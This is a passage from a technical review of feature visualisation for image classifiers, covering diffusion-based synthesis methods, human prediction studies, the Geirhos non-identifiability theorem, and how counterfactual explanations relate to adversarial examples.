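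A second study asked 42 people to use the synthesised images to predict how a unit would respond to altered photographs. For inner units, they were right 95 per cent of the time with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the older Fourier method. These differences are much smaller than those in the ratings, which suggests that an image can look much clearer without helping people predict the unit's response much better.

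VITAL takes about 40 seconds to synthesise an image of a class, including processing the references, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO. Synthesising an image for an inner unit takes two to three minutes.

The choice of references can also separate the different things a unit responds to. One channel in ResNet50 responded to both burritos and dogs' bodies, and MACO's image mixed the two. Görgün and colleagues grouped the channel's reference patches by similarity and synthesised an image from each group, producing one of a burrito and one of a dog.

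### Optimising the inputs of a diffusion model

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, use Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. It removes noise from a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels. They run it with a deterministic sampler, so the same starting noise and text always give the same image. The unit's response is then an ordinary function of these inputs, and gradient ascent can maximise it:

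max a(D(z₀(z_T, C₁…C_T, ∅₁…∅_T)))

Here z_T is the starting noise, z₀ is the fully denoised result and D is the decoder. C₁…C_T are numerical codes for the text, one for each of the T denoising steps. ∅₁…∅_T are the codes for an empty text, which classifier-free guidance uses for its second prediction. The search can change z_T and all of these codes, while the weights of both networks stay fixed.

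Each update runs the whole denoising process, decodes the image and measures the unit's response. Backpropagation then carries the gradient through the classifier, the decoder and every denoising step to the starting noise and text codes. Storing all the intermediate results would take too much memory, so the method recomputes them when needed. This takes a lot of computation. In a related search, Augustin and colleagues used 15 updates of 25 denoising steps each, or 375 steps per image.

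The method gives the classifier only finished images, which avoids the unreliable gradients that noisy images produce. It also averages the objective over random crops with a little added noise to make adversarial changes less likely.

To give the search a reasonable starting point, a vision-language model first lists the objects in the training images that activate the unit most. Stable Diffusion then generates photographs of each object, and the search starts from the text for the object whose photographs activate the unit most on average. The result therefore depends on the training images as well as the unit and the generator.

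Augustin and colleagues used this method to compare four units in the last hidden layer of a large residual network. All four responded to water, but the synthesised images showed a different kind of water for each unit. They then measured how strongly each unit's images activated the other units.

| Unit they maximised | Its mean activation | Highest mean activation among the other three |
|---|---|---|
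| 319 | 18.02 | 1.44 |
| 373 | 17.56 | 0.35 |
| 494 | 18.21 | 2.67 |
| 798 | 12.66 | 1.27 |

If the units had responded to water in general, each set of images should have excited all four. The low values in the last column show that the differences between the images affect the network's response. The values do not show which visual difference is responsible, or rule out that something other than water also excites these units.

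The same framework can produce counterfactual images if the objective rewards a target class and similarity to a photograph. It can also reveal units that respond to an object's background.

### Searching through text

*DiffExplainer* (2025) optimises only the text input of a diffusion model. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a version whose input starts with the words "photo of", followed by five codes that need not correspond to real words. Gradient ascent adjusts these codes to raise the unit's average response to the generated images.

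This works best when text can describe what activates the unit. Unlike a class such as "goldfish", an inner unit may respond to a particular curve or mesh that has no short description. *DEXTER* (2025) restricts the search further by using only real words. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to a feature that seemed to respond to wing-like patterns, the best image reached an activation of 1.4, compared with about 15 for other methods.

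*LINE* does not need gradients. A language model proposes a description, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the unit's average response to them is the description's score. The language model then uses the scores to propose another description, usually for ten rounds. The images tend to activate units more strongly than *DEXTER*'s but often less strongly than *DiffExplainer*'s. Because the search starts from ImageNet class names, it can miss concepts unrelated to them, and it failed to find a feature for graduation clothing.

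### From one maximum to a distribution

Even with a perfect model of natural images, maximisation would still favour extreme examples. Zhou and colleagues instead look for a distribution of images that excite the unit on average but otherwise stay as close as possible to natural images.

Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the unit's response. The aim is to find a distribution q with an average response of at least m and the smallest possible Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p:

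KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))]

This is the average, over images drawn from q, of the logarithm of how much more probable they are under q than under p. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The solution is the tilted distribution

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(βs(x))].

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β controls how strongly the distribution favours high responses. If natural images already have an average response of m or more, β is zero. Otherwise, β is the value that makes the average under q_β exactly m, if one exists. There is at most one such value, because the average rises with β as long as the response varies.

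To see why q_β is the closest distribution, take any q that meets the requirement. Since log(q_β(x)/p(x)) = βs(x) − log Z, its divergence from p splits into

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + βE_q[s(x)] − log Z.

The average response E_q[s(x)] is at least m, so the last two terms together are at least βm − log Z. For q_β itself, the first term is zero and the average is m, which gives KL(q_β‖p) = βm − log Z. Therefore

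KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q_β‖p) + KL(q‖q_β).

The final term is positive unless q and q_β are the same, so every other distribution that meets the requirement is further from natural images. The same inequality applies when searching through text. If no text produces the tilted distribution, even the best text that reaches the required response produces a distribution further from natural images than the tilted one.

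Suppose that a feature has a response of 1 in 1 per cent of natural images and 0 in the rest. With β = 5, each image with the feature receives a weight of e⁵, or about 148.4, and every other image receives a weight of 1. Then

Z = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 148.4 ≈ 2.47,

and the share of samples with the feature is 1.484/2.474, or about 60 per cent. No other distribution that shows the feature this often is closer to natural images. The divergence is about 2.09, compared with 4.61 for a distribution in which every image has the feature.

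Unlike sampling, maximisation returns the single most probable image under a combination of response and prior. In many dimensions, the most probable point can be very unlike a typical sample. A standard Gaussian distribution over 150,528 pixel values is densest at zero, which is a flat image, but almost all its samples lie about 388 units from zero.

Choosing the photographs that excite a unit most is equivalent to setting a threshold on its response. When high responses are rare, most of the selected images lie just above the threshold, so a small change to it can change much of the selection.

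### Sampling with EnergyDPS

EnergyDPS is the method that Zhou and colleagues developed to draw approximate samples from the tilted distribution. It uses an existing diffusion model as p and needs no further training for each new unit:

```
x ← random noise
for i = N down to 1:
    x̂ ← the diffusion model's estimate of the finished image, given x
    g ← gradient of s(x̂) with respect to x
    x ← the ordinary denoising step, with fresh noise
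    x ← x + ζᵢ β g
return x
```

The step size ζᵢ can differ at each noise level. The method measures the unit's response to an estimate of the finished image, which gives a more useful gradient than measuring it on the noisy image. Unlike DiG-IN, it runs the denoising process only once.

The estimate also makes the samples approximate. A noisy image could develop into many finished images, and an exact method would average exp(βs) over all of them. EnergyDPS evaluates the response only once, at an estimate of their average. Zhou and colleagues prove that guidance with the exact correction would produce the tilted distribution, but their proof does not cover this approximation. In their experiments, they also depart from the formula by turning off the guidance once the response passes a limit.

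They tested the method on features from a transcoder, a variant of a sparse autoencoder, in a middle layer of DINOv3. DINOv3 is an image encoder that turns images into numerical representations but does not assign classes, so the results provide no direct evidence about how a classifier chooses an answer. They calculated a feature's response as 0.3 times its highest activation in the image plus 0.7 times its average positive activation.

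For each of 100 random features, Zhou and colleagues showed raters four images from each method without naming the method. The raters described what the images had in common and scored how clear it was from 1 to 4. There were only six raters: four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite.

| Method | Human score | GPT score | Gemini score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
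| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 | 96 |
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 | 48 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 | 217 |

The average activations were similar, at 16.2 for EnergyDPS, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer, so stronger activation does not explain the higher scores. But the human result depends heavily on one rater, who gave EnergyDPS an average of 3.57 and MACO only 1.02, while another gave them 2.90 and 2.77. Combining the four raters' averages gives overall scores of 2.88, 2.02 and 1.79 for the three methods, slightly different from the published ones. Every rater scored EnergyDPS highest, but four people are too few to estimate the size of its advantage.

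EnergyDPS images also scored lower for individual neurons than for transcoder features. GPT-5.4 gave the images for 100 neurons an average rating of 2.24, compared with 2.90 for the transcoder features. This fits the idea that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

Varying the strength of the guidance can show more about a feature than a single image that maximises the response. For one feature, samples with low responses showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court. As the response increased, a tennis ball became the main object and the surroundings varied more. An image synthesised only for the highest response might not have shown the court.

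### What comes from the generator

Görgün and colleagues object that, when a method uses a generative model, it is unclear which parts of the image come from the network under study. This problem arises with the tilted distribution, which gives two images with the same response the same weight, so their relative frequency stays the same as in p. Suppose that 90 per cent of natural images with a feature also show sand. If the unit's response depends only on the feature, 90 per cent of the tilted samples with the feature will also show sand, whatever the value of β. The samples therefore show which natural images excite the unit, but not which parts of those images are responsible.

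Zhou and colleagues point out that hand-built constraints influence the image too. A search that maximises s(x) − λR(x), where R is a penalty such as total variation, looks for the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). The penalty therefore acts as a prior proportional to exp(−λR(x)), which favours smooth images regardless of what activates the unit. MACO's fixed spectrum and VITAL's reference images also add information that does not come from the unit.

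This argument is a good reply to the idea that older methods are neutral, but some priors are still more misleading than others. People can often recognise blur or a repeated texture as an artefact, but a realistic beach looks like meaningful content, so they may wrongly conclude that the unit responds to it.

An outside influence can greatly change an image's content with little effect on the unit's response. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues guided EnergyDPS with both a DINOv3 feature and a text description of a great white shark. Across four images, the feature's response stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the score for matching the text rose from 4.2 to 40.8. A high activation therefore does not show that the unit determined what appears in the image.

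Changing the generator shows roughly how much it influences the results. Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model, trained on ImageNet, with one trained only on faces. One automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another hardly changed. *LINE* compared three text-to-image generators and found no significant difference in the highest activations they produced. One generator produced fairly photographic images and the other two produced more stylised ones, so this difference in style came from the generator.

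A generator can also leave out features that the unit responds to. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural patterns that the network uses. The problem is greater in specialised fields such as medical and satellite imaging, where *LINE* notes that good generators may not exist.

The opposite test keeps the generator fixed and changes the classifier. Augustin and colleagues started from the same Stable Diffusion images and searched for changes that would make a robust classifier confident in a class and an ordinary one unsure. The objects became smooth and cartoon-like, with little texture. When the researchers swapped the two classifiers, the images gained texture and the shapes changed considerably. The generator and starting images were the same, so these differences must come from the classifiers.

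Real photographs provide a further check. In another comparison, Augustin and colleagues synthesised images that CLIP classified with high confidence but an ordinary ImageNet classifier did not. Some images for "wooden spoon" showed a spoon on a wooden table. When they searched a large collection of photographs for the same scene, CLIP assigned two real examples to "wooden spoon" with probabilities of 0.94 and 0.99, so the error also occurred on real images. The check was harder for "space bar", for which the synthesised images showed those words against a background of outer space, because the search found only a few similar photographs. CLIP's probabilities for the two they showed were 0.81 and 0.40.

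## Testing whether the synthesised image explains the unit

A synthesised image can excite a unit strongly and look like a familiar object without explaining how the unit responds to photographs. Researchers have tested the explanation by asking people to use the image to predict the unit's responses, comparing how the network processes the image and photographs, and working out how far knowing a function's maximum constrains its other values. The natural baseline for these tests is a handful of real photographs that excite the unit strongly, since anyone with a dataset can find them without optimisation.

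### Predicting responses to photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested units that were channel averages in Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet). In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one that excited the unit strongly and one that excited it weakly, and had to pick the strong one. Reference images beside them illustrated the unit's highest and lowest responses, and were either synthesised with the method of Olah and colleagues or chosen from real photographs.

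The ten participants were right 82 per cent of the time with synthesised references and 92 per cent with photographs. Without references, they were close to chance, which was 50 per cent. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Units that looked especially easy to interpret gave similar results to randomly chosen ones. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than lay participants. With a single reference image, accuracy fell to 65 per cent for synthesised images and 73 per cent for photographs.

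Synthesised images therefore contain information about the unit, but the task was easy. The two photographs came from the extremes of the unit's responses, and most images fall between those extremes. The task also suits reference photographs. If the photographs that activate a unit most strongly show dogs on grass, a participant can choose the new photograph with grass in it, whether or not the unit responds to grass.

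Participants can also succeed by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of task but replaced the high-response references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what excites it. Accuracy was still above the 50 per cent expected by chance, at 60.0 per cent for a residual network and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, presumably because the low-response references helped people rule out one of the answers. This baseline differs between networks, so their scores are hard to compare. Elimination probably does not explain the whole advantage of photographs over synthesised images, though, since photographs also did better when Borowski and colleagues showed one high-response image and no low-response ones.

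### Predicting the effect of a change

Supporters of activation maximisation could reply that predicting responses to whole photographs is the wrong test. Olah and colleagues argued that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. If a photograph of a dog activates a unit, it doesn't show whether the unit responds to the eye or the whole face, whereas a synthesised image might contain only the eye.

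Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit in Inception-V1 and covered part of each with a plain square, 90 pixels on each side. They placed the square where it reduced the unit's response most in one copy, and where the response stayed highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more, so they needed to know which part of the photograph excited the unit.

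The study involved 323 crowdsourced participants, with 50 in each of the five conditions of the main analysis. The two lead researchers also did the task to estimate the best performance one could expect. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Reference images | Crowdsourced participants | Lead researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised images | 67 | 69 |
| Photographs | 67 | 73 |
| Both kinds | 67 | 68 |
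| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66 | 70 |
| None | 60 | 62 |

The paper's abstract gives 68 per cent for synthesised images, a difference far smaller than the four-point margin of error. All four kinds of reference helped a little, and none was significantly better than another. Even the improvement over having no references looks modest, because simply choosing the copy in which the square covers the less varied area gives 63 per cent correct without any information about the unit.

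These results count against the claim that synthesised images are especially good at isolating causes. They do not show that the images are useless for this, because a fixed square removes features crudely and may cover only part of an eye, or an eye and half an ear. People also tended to do better when the two copies produced very different responses, which suggests that some trials were hard because the squares had little effect on the unit's response.

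### Newer networks and newer methods

The advantage of photographs extends beyond Inception-V1. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task with whole photographs on 767 units in nine networks, including a vision transformer, a modern convolutional network and two CLIP models. More than 1,900 people took part, and they were right about 80 per cent of the time with photographs as references. The researchers made no synthesised images for vision transformers, because there was no generally accepted method. For the other networks, participants did worse with synthesised images than with photographs.

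Synthesised images from a robust version of one residual network were significantly more helpful than those from the ordinary version, perhaps because they contained less noise. Photographs were much more helpful than synthesised images, even for the robust network.

For two of the networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones around the 99th percentile of the unit's responses. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthesised images and also dropped sharply with photographs. A person who can recognise the images that activate a unit most may therefore have little idea how it responds to images that activate it only slightly less.

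Synthesised images tended to be less helpful for more accurate classifiers. But researchers had developed the synthesis method mainly on GoogLeNet, so the decline may come partly from the method rather than the units.

Newer synthesis methods have had only some of these tests. Besides their results for inner units, Görgün and colleagues report how accurately people predicted the effect on four class units of covering part of a photograph. Participants were right 100 per cent of the time with VITAL, 93 per cent with MACO and 90 per cent with the older Fourier method. The study does not report how people did with photographs or with no reference images, so it cannot show whether VITAL would beat the simplest alternative. Its scores also cannot be compared with the earlier 67 per cent, because even the older Fourier method did far better on inner units in this study, probably because the questions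 were much easier.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar covering task for MACO, based on 57 photographs. It compares synthesis methods with one another but does not include natural references either. The ratings that favoured EnergyDPS measured how clear its images were, not whether people could use them to predict anything.

Colin and colleagues gave participants tasks that, unlike a choice between two images, could not be solved by elimination. Participants saw a MACO image of a sparse-autoencoder feature, nine photographs that activated it and heatmaps of where it responded. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The researchers tested features from six vision transformers and analysed responses from 377 people. They scored clicks on a scale where 50 corresponds to a place with average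 activation, and the networks' typical scores ranged from 71 to 86.

People can clearly learn something about these features from the combined material, but we don't know how much the MACO image contributed, because everyone saw it together with the photographs and heatmaps. The study also found that confidence is a poor guide to understanding. Participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, but that network ranked last for locating features and for agreement between people's descriptions.

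### Comparing the network's internal activations

A person might fail to predict a unit's response because the image contains the right features in a form that people cannot recognise. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) therefore developed a test that needs no human judgement. If a synthesised image of a cat explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same parts of each layer as photographs of cats do.

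For each layer, the test lists the activations that two images produce and calculates Spearman's rank correlation between the lists. This correlation compares the order of the values and ignores their size. Suppose that one image produces the activations 8, 5, 2 and 0 at four places in a layer, and another produces 30, 1, 9 and 0 at the same places. Their ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 2, 4. With n values and differences dᵢ between the ranks, the correlation is

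ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8.

The second image's much larger activation of 30 does not change the result, because it is still the highest in its list. This is useful because synthesised images often produce far larger activations than photographs do.

A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because even unrelated photographs activate some of the same places. Geirhos and colleagues therefore use two baselines: the average correlation between photographs of the same class, ρ_same, and between photographs of different classes, ρ_different. If ρ_synth is the average correlation between synthesised images and photographs of their class, the normalised score is

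s = (ρ_synth − ρ_different) / (ρ_same − ρ_different).

The score is 1 if the synthesised image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them only as much as photographs of other classes do. If the three correlations were 0.28 for synthesised images, 0.40 within a class and 0.25 between classes, the score would be (0.28 − 0.25)/(0.40 − 0.25), or 0.2.

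The researchers ran the test on ten random ImageNet classes in Inception-V1, with ten images per class produced by the method of Olah and colleagues. They used class units because what these units should respond to is known in advance. The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

The low scores continued into layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects. Differences in only the earliest layers would not matter much, since a drawing of a cat can have unusual colours and textures and still show a cat. The rise in scores near the final layer is weak evidence that the images explain the unit, because the search optimises a class unit in that layer, and similar activations just before it can arise from different activations in earlier layers.

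Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image would fail by recalculating the baselines with photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same unfamiliar object still resembled one another more than synthesised images resembled photographs of their class. Unfamiliarity alone therefore does not explain the result, although synthesised images may be much further from the training data than these photographs.

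The test could give a lower similarity score to an image that showed only the causes of a response, without the usual sky or grass, because it compares entire layers, including channels that have little influence on the class. A misleading image can also pass. If a unit responds to grass and the synthesised image shows a realistic cow on grass, the network will process it much like a photograph of a cow, but a person may conclude that the unit detects cows. Photographs pass almost automatically, and they can mislead in the same way.

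Görgün and colleagues do not report this test for VITAL, but they did compare activations in the layer just before the output for five breeds of dog. On a two-dimensional map of these activations, VITAL's images fell among the photographs of their breed, while images from the older Fourier method collapsed to a single point away from all the photographs. This is encouraging, but VITAL optimises its images to match the activations of photographs, so we should expect similarity in the layers it matches. A high score in other layers would be better evidence. Even in the matched layers, a high score is not guaranteed, because the rank correlation depends on the position of each activation, which VITAL ignores.

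### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

Even if a search finds the image that most activates a unit, knowing where a function is highest normally reveals little about its values elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues formalised this in a theorem about what anyone could predict from the two extremes of a unit's response.

Let f(x) be the response, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, for images whose pixel values also lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that the search finds an image x_max with the highest response f_max and an image x_min with the lowest response f_min. Together, these form the visualisation

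Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max).

A decoder D is any rule that turns this information into a predicted response for every possible image. It could be a computer program or a person's judgement.

One decoder needs no insight at all. It predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max for every image, so its error is never more than half the range. The theorem states that no decoder can guarantee a smaller error. For every decoder D and every function f in certain broad classes, the same class contains a function f′ with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

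maxₓ |f′(x) − D(Φ(f′))(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2.

Some other function has exactly the same extremes, and for at least one image the decoder's prediction of that function's response is wrong by at least half the range. A second theorem shows that the extremes do not even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The proof constructs two functions that share the same extremes but disagree in between. Take an "image" with a single pixel x and let

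f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and f₂(x) = min(1, 2x).

The functions f₁ and f₂ are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so both allow the same visualisation. But f₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises, while f₂ rises immediately and reaches 1 at x = 0.5. A decoder given only the visualisation has to make the same prediction for both functions at x = 0.5. If it predicts 0.5, it is wrong by 0.5 for each function, and any other prediction is further from one of them.

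The flat parts give each function more than one lowest or highest point. The argument does not depend on this, because tilting the flat parts very slightly would make the extremes unique and leave the functions almost as far apart at the midpoint. Each function is also simple enough for a network with one ReLU to compute. For example, f₂(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x).

Showing more images that excite the unit does not remove the problem, because two functions can share their five or ten highest points and differ elsewhere. The same argument applies to photographs that strongly excite a unit. It also applies to VITAL, because its reference photographs and the resulting image cover only a small part of the input space.

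### Which functions escape the theorem

Assumptions about f can rule out some of the alternatives, but only if they are very strong. Knowing that f is a neural network, or that its training found the best possible predictions for some distribution of data, is not enough. Knowing that f is piecewise linear or never decreases is not enough either, because f₁ and f₂ have both properties.

Assuming convexity helps a little, because a convex function never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph, which rules out f₂. But f₁ and f(x) = x are both convex and have the same extremes, and they differ by one half at the midpoint. Any prediction of the midpoint value based only on convexity and the extremes must therefore be wrong by at least a quarter of the range for one of these two functions.

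A limit on how fast the function can change, called a Lipschitz constant, can help more. In the example, a maximum slope of 2 still allows both f₁ and f₂, but a maximum slope of 1 leaves only the straight line, because no other function can rise from 0 to 1 in the available distance. The limit therefore helps only if it is small enough and the person interpreting the image knows it. The outputs of robust networks tend to change more slowly, which may be one reason their synthesised images helped people more.

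Only constant functions and linear functions of a single input are completely exempt from this result. With several inputs, even a linear function can be impossible to predict from its maximiser, because limits on each pixel can make the maximiser depend only on the signs of the weights, as in the earlier example of a linear score. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty in the search could fix this for linear functions, as it did in that example.

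### How much the theorem matters in practice

A guarantee for every function and every input is a very strict standard, because the decoder fails if it makes one bad prediction on any array of pixels, including noise that no camera would produce. Someone who studies a real network usually cares about photographs, and also has other information, such as the training data and the unit's responses to further images.

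The theorem is also compatible with the experiments in which people predicted responses better than chance, because it allows a person to be right about a particular unit. It rules out a guarantee that the same way of reading the images will work for every unit with those extremes. It is still unknown how often ordinary training produces units that mislead people. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but this does not show that they are common.

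Units that behave more like linear functions may be easier for people to interpret, which would fit the theory. For 84 units in Inception-V1, the researchers started the search from photographs that strongly excited each unit and measured how much the gradient turned during the first steps. People tended to be more accurate on units whose gradient turned less, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and accuracy. But a measure of how far the entire path strayed from a straight line showed no relationship with accuracy, so the evidence is preliminary.

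Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it. This seems right, because a picture of curved fur can suggest an idea that nobody would have thought to test, but cannot show on its own that the idea is correct. Outside auditors have another reason for caution, since a model's owner can alter these images while barely changing how the network behaves on ordinary photographs.

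### A short checking procedure

Testing an explanation of a unit requires images that weren't used to form it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) automate one version of this test in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. Their method groups the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly and proposes a description for each group. A text-to-image model then generates new pictures from each description, and the method measures how reliably they activate the neuron. For one neuron in a small residual network, the method proposed both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for the beard pictures and 0.98 for the coat pictures.

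This can expose a wrong description, but a high rate does not prove that a description is specific enough. Pictures of curly coats usually also show dogs, so the neuron might be responding to something else about the dog. A fuller check would combine new examples with controlled changes:

1. Synthesise several images from different starting points, and look at photographs that excite the unit strongly. Write down what the unit seems to respond to and what should leave it inactive, such as "curly fur on any animal, but not smooth-haired dogs".
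2. Measure the unit's response to new photographs with and without the feature. Include photographs from the middle of its range, since an explanation that works only for the extremes says little about ordinary images.
3. Remove the feature from some photographs and add it to others. Make changes of similar size elsewhere in the same photographs, to check that the unit is not simply reacting to the editing.
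4. If the image is meant to help people, ask some who have not seen the hypothesis to predict these responses. Give one group the synthesised images, another group natural examples and a third group no references.
5. Compare the synthesised image's activations with those of photographs, layer by layer. If they differ through most of the network, rely on the results from photographs and treat the image only as the source of the idea.

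## Finding the smallest change that flips a prediction

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest edit to an image that changes the classifier's prediction. Unlike editing a photograph to test an idea about the classifier, it does not require someone to have the idea first. The smallest edit usually produces an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged but receives a different prediction. Most methods therefore alter the classifier, the distance measure or the permitted edits so that people can interpret the change.

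### The definition and the objective

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement about a single decision. The statement gives the values of certain variables that led to the system's score, and other values that would have led to a different score if the rest had stayed the same. For example, a bank refused someone a loan because they earned £30,000, but would have granted it if they had earned £45,000. The paper proposes such explanations because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people little right to an explanation of automated decisions. Counterfactual explanations could help people understand, contest or change a decision without forcing companies to reveal how their systems work.

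For images, the constrained problem introduced earlier is to minimise the distance d(x, x′) between the original x and an image x′ that the classifier assigns to the target class t. The class changes in a single jump at the boundary, so this condition gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The penalty form replaces it with a term that shrinks gradually as the score approaches a desired value y′:

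minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The weight λ sets the trade-off between reaching the desired score and staying close to the original. The 2017 paper raises λ in stages until the score is close enough, and repeats the search from several random starting points because a single run can get stuck in a poor solution.

The earlier linear score, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, shows the effect of λ. The input (3, 2) scores 12, and the prediction changes from "A" to "B" when the score falls below zero. If the desired score is −1 and d is the squared distance, the best solution scores 13/(1 + 25λ) − 1. With λ = 0.1 this is about 2.7, so the prediction is still "A". The score reaches zero at λ = 0.48. With λ = 1 the score is −0.5 and the change has length 2.5, slightly more than the minimum of 2.4 needed to reach the boundary.

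Some papers attach λ to the distance instead, so that a large λ means a small change. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, start from that version but then replace it with a fixed budget ε:

maximise log p_t(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε

A budget is easier to interpret than a weight, but it yields the image within the budget that the classifier assigns to t most confidently, even if a much smaller change would have flipped the prediction.

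### Target, confidence and distance

The target can be any other class or a particular one. If any class will do, the result is usually a similar class, such as another breed of dog. Choosing a particular class answers a more specific question, but a small change can't always produce the chosen class. Boreiko and colleagues found that no method they tested could turn a paddle into a bearskin hat within the allowed amount of change. They mostly chose targets from the same category as the original, such as other fruits for a fig, or used the classifier's second most likely class.

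At the boundary, the classifier gives two classes equal probability, so most methods require some confidence in the target class. Suppose the linear score above is the gap between two logits. The boundary is 2.4 away from (3, 2), but reaching a probability of 90 per cent for "B" requires moving about 2.84, and 99 per cent requires about 3.32. Networks differ in how closely their probabilities match their accuracy, so Boreiko and colleagues rescaled the probabilities before comparing networks.

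Raising the classifier's confidence in the new prediction often makes a change easier to see, but it can also add changes that the new prediction does not need. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the example of two altered loan applications that both succeed and differ only in the applicant's gender. Someone who saw only the one further from the original application might wrongly conclude that gender affected the decision. Showing the closest one avoids this mistake. A counterfactual image with a needlessly altered background can mislead people in the same way.

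The distance measure determines how the change is distributed. Suppose 100 pixels affect the score equally and their changes must add up to 1. Changing one pixel by 1 gives a squared distance of 1, while changing all 100 by 0.01 gives 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. Squared distance is therefore smaller when the change is spread across pixels. Absolute distance, the sum of the sizes of the changes, is 1 in both cases. If one pixel has even a slightly larger effect than the others, minimising absolute distance means changing that pixel alone until it reaches the limit of its range.

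In the linear example, squared distance gives the change (−1.44, −1.92), which alters both inputs. Absolute distance gives (0, −3), which alters only the input with the larger weight. The 2017 paper recommends absolute distance because people can more easily understand a change to a few variables. It also divides each variable's change by how much that variable normally varies. Without scaling, squared distance produced absurd results for a network that predicted law students' marks. In one case, with the student's race held fixed, the suggested change raised a grade average from 2.7 to 8.4.

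Pixels share a scale, so changes to them can be compared directly. But a single pixel means little to a person, and changing only a few does not guarantee a useful explanation.

### Why the nearest image is usually adversarial

As in activation maximisation, tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the score. Take a linear score of 150,528 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and change every value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. If every change is in the direction that raises the score, the total effect is

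150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the score is the gap between two logits, an increase of 5.9 can raise the probability of the target class from 5 to 95 per cent. Random pixel changes of the same size as those that produce this increase would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.015.

A visible change could have the same effect on the score, for example by moving about 590 values across their entire range, from black to full brightness or the reverse. Its absolute distance would be about 590, like that of the invisible change. But its ordinary distance, the square root of the squared distance, would be about 24, compared with 1.5 for the invisible change. A search that minimises ordinary distance will therefore choose the invisible change.

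In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument and tested it on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by a quarter of its range, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. People could still read the digits, and the pattern of changes did not look like the difference between a 3 and a 7. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that a small change is enough to flip a linear classifier's prediction when the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector. That length tends to grow with the number of inputs.

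Many deep networks are close enough to linear around a given image for the same effect to occur. Freiesleben adds an explanation based on the training data. Photographs fill a tiny part of the input space, and those of different classes are usually far apart. The nearest input with a different label is therefore likely to lie in a region where training did little to determine the classifier's answers.

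### Mathematics or purpose

The 2017 paper describes an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name". It identifies two differences: adversarial methods use unsuitable distance measures, and their results lie slightly outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent but differ in meaning. An explanation about income uses a concept people understand, whereas a list of pixel changes does not. Browne and Swift conclude that explaining deep networks will require ways to interpret their internal representations.

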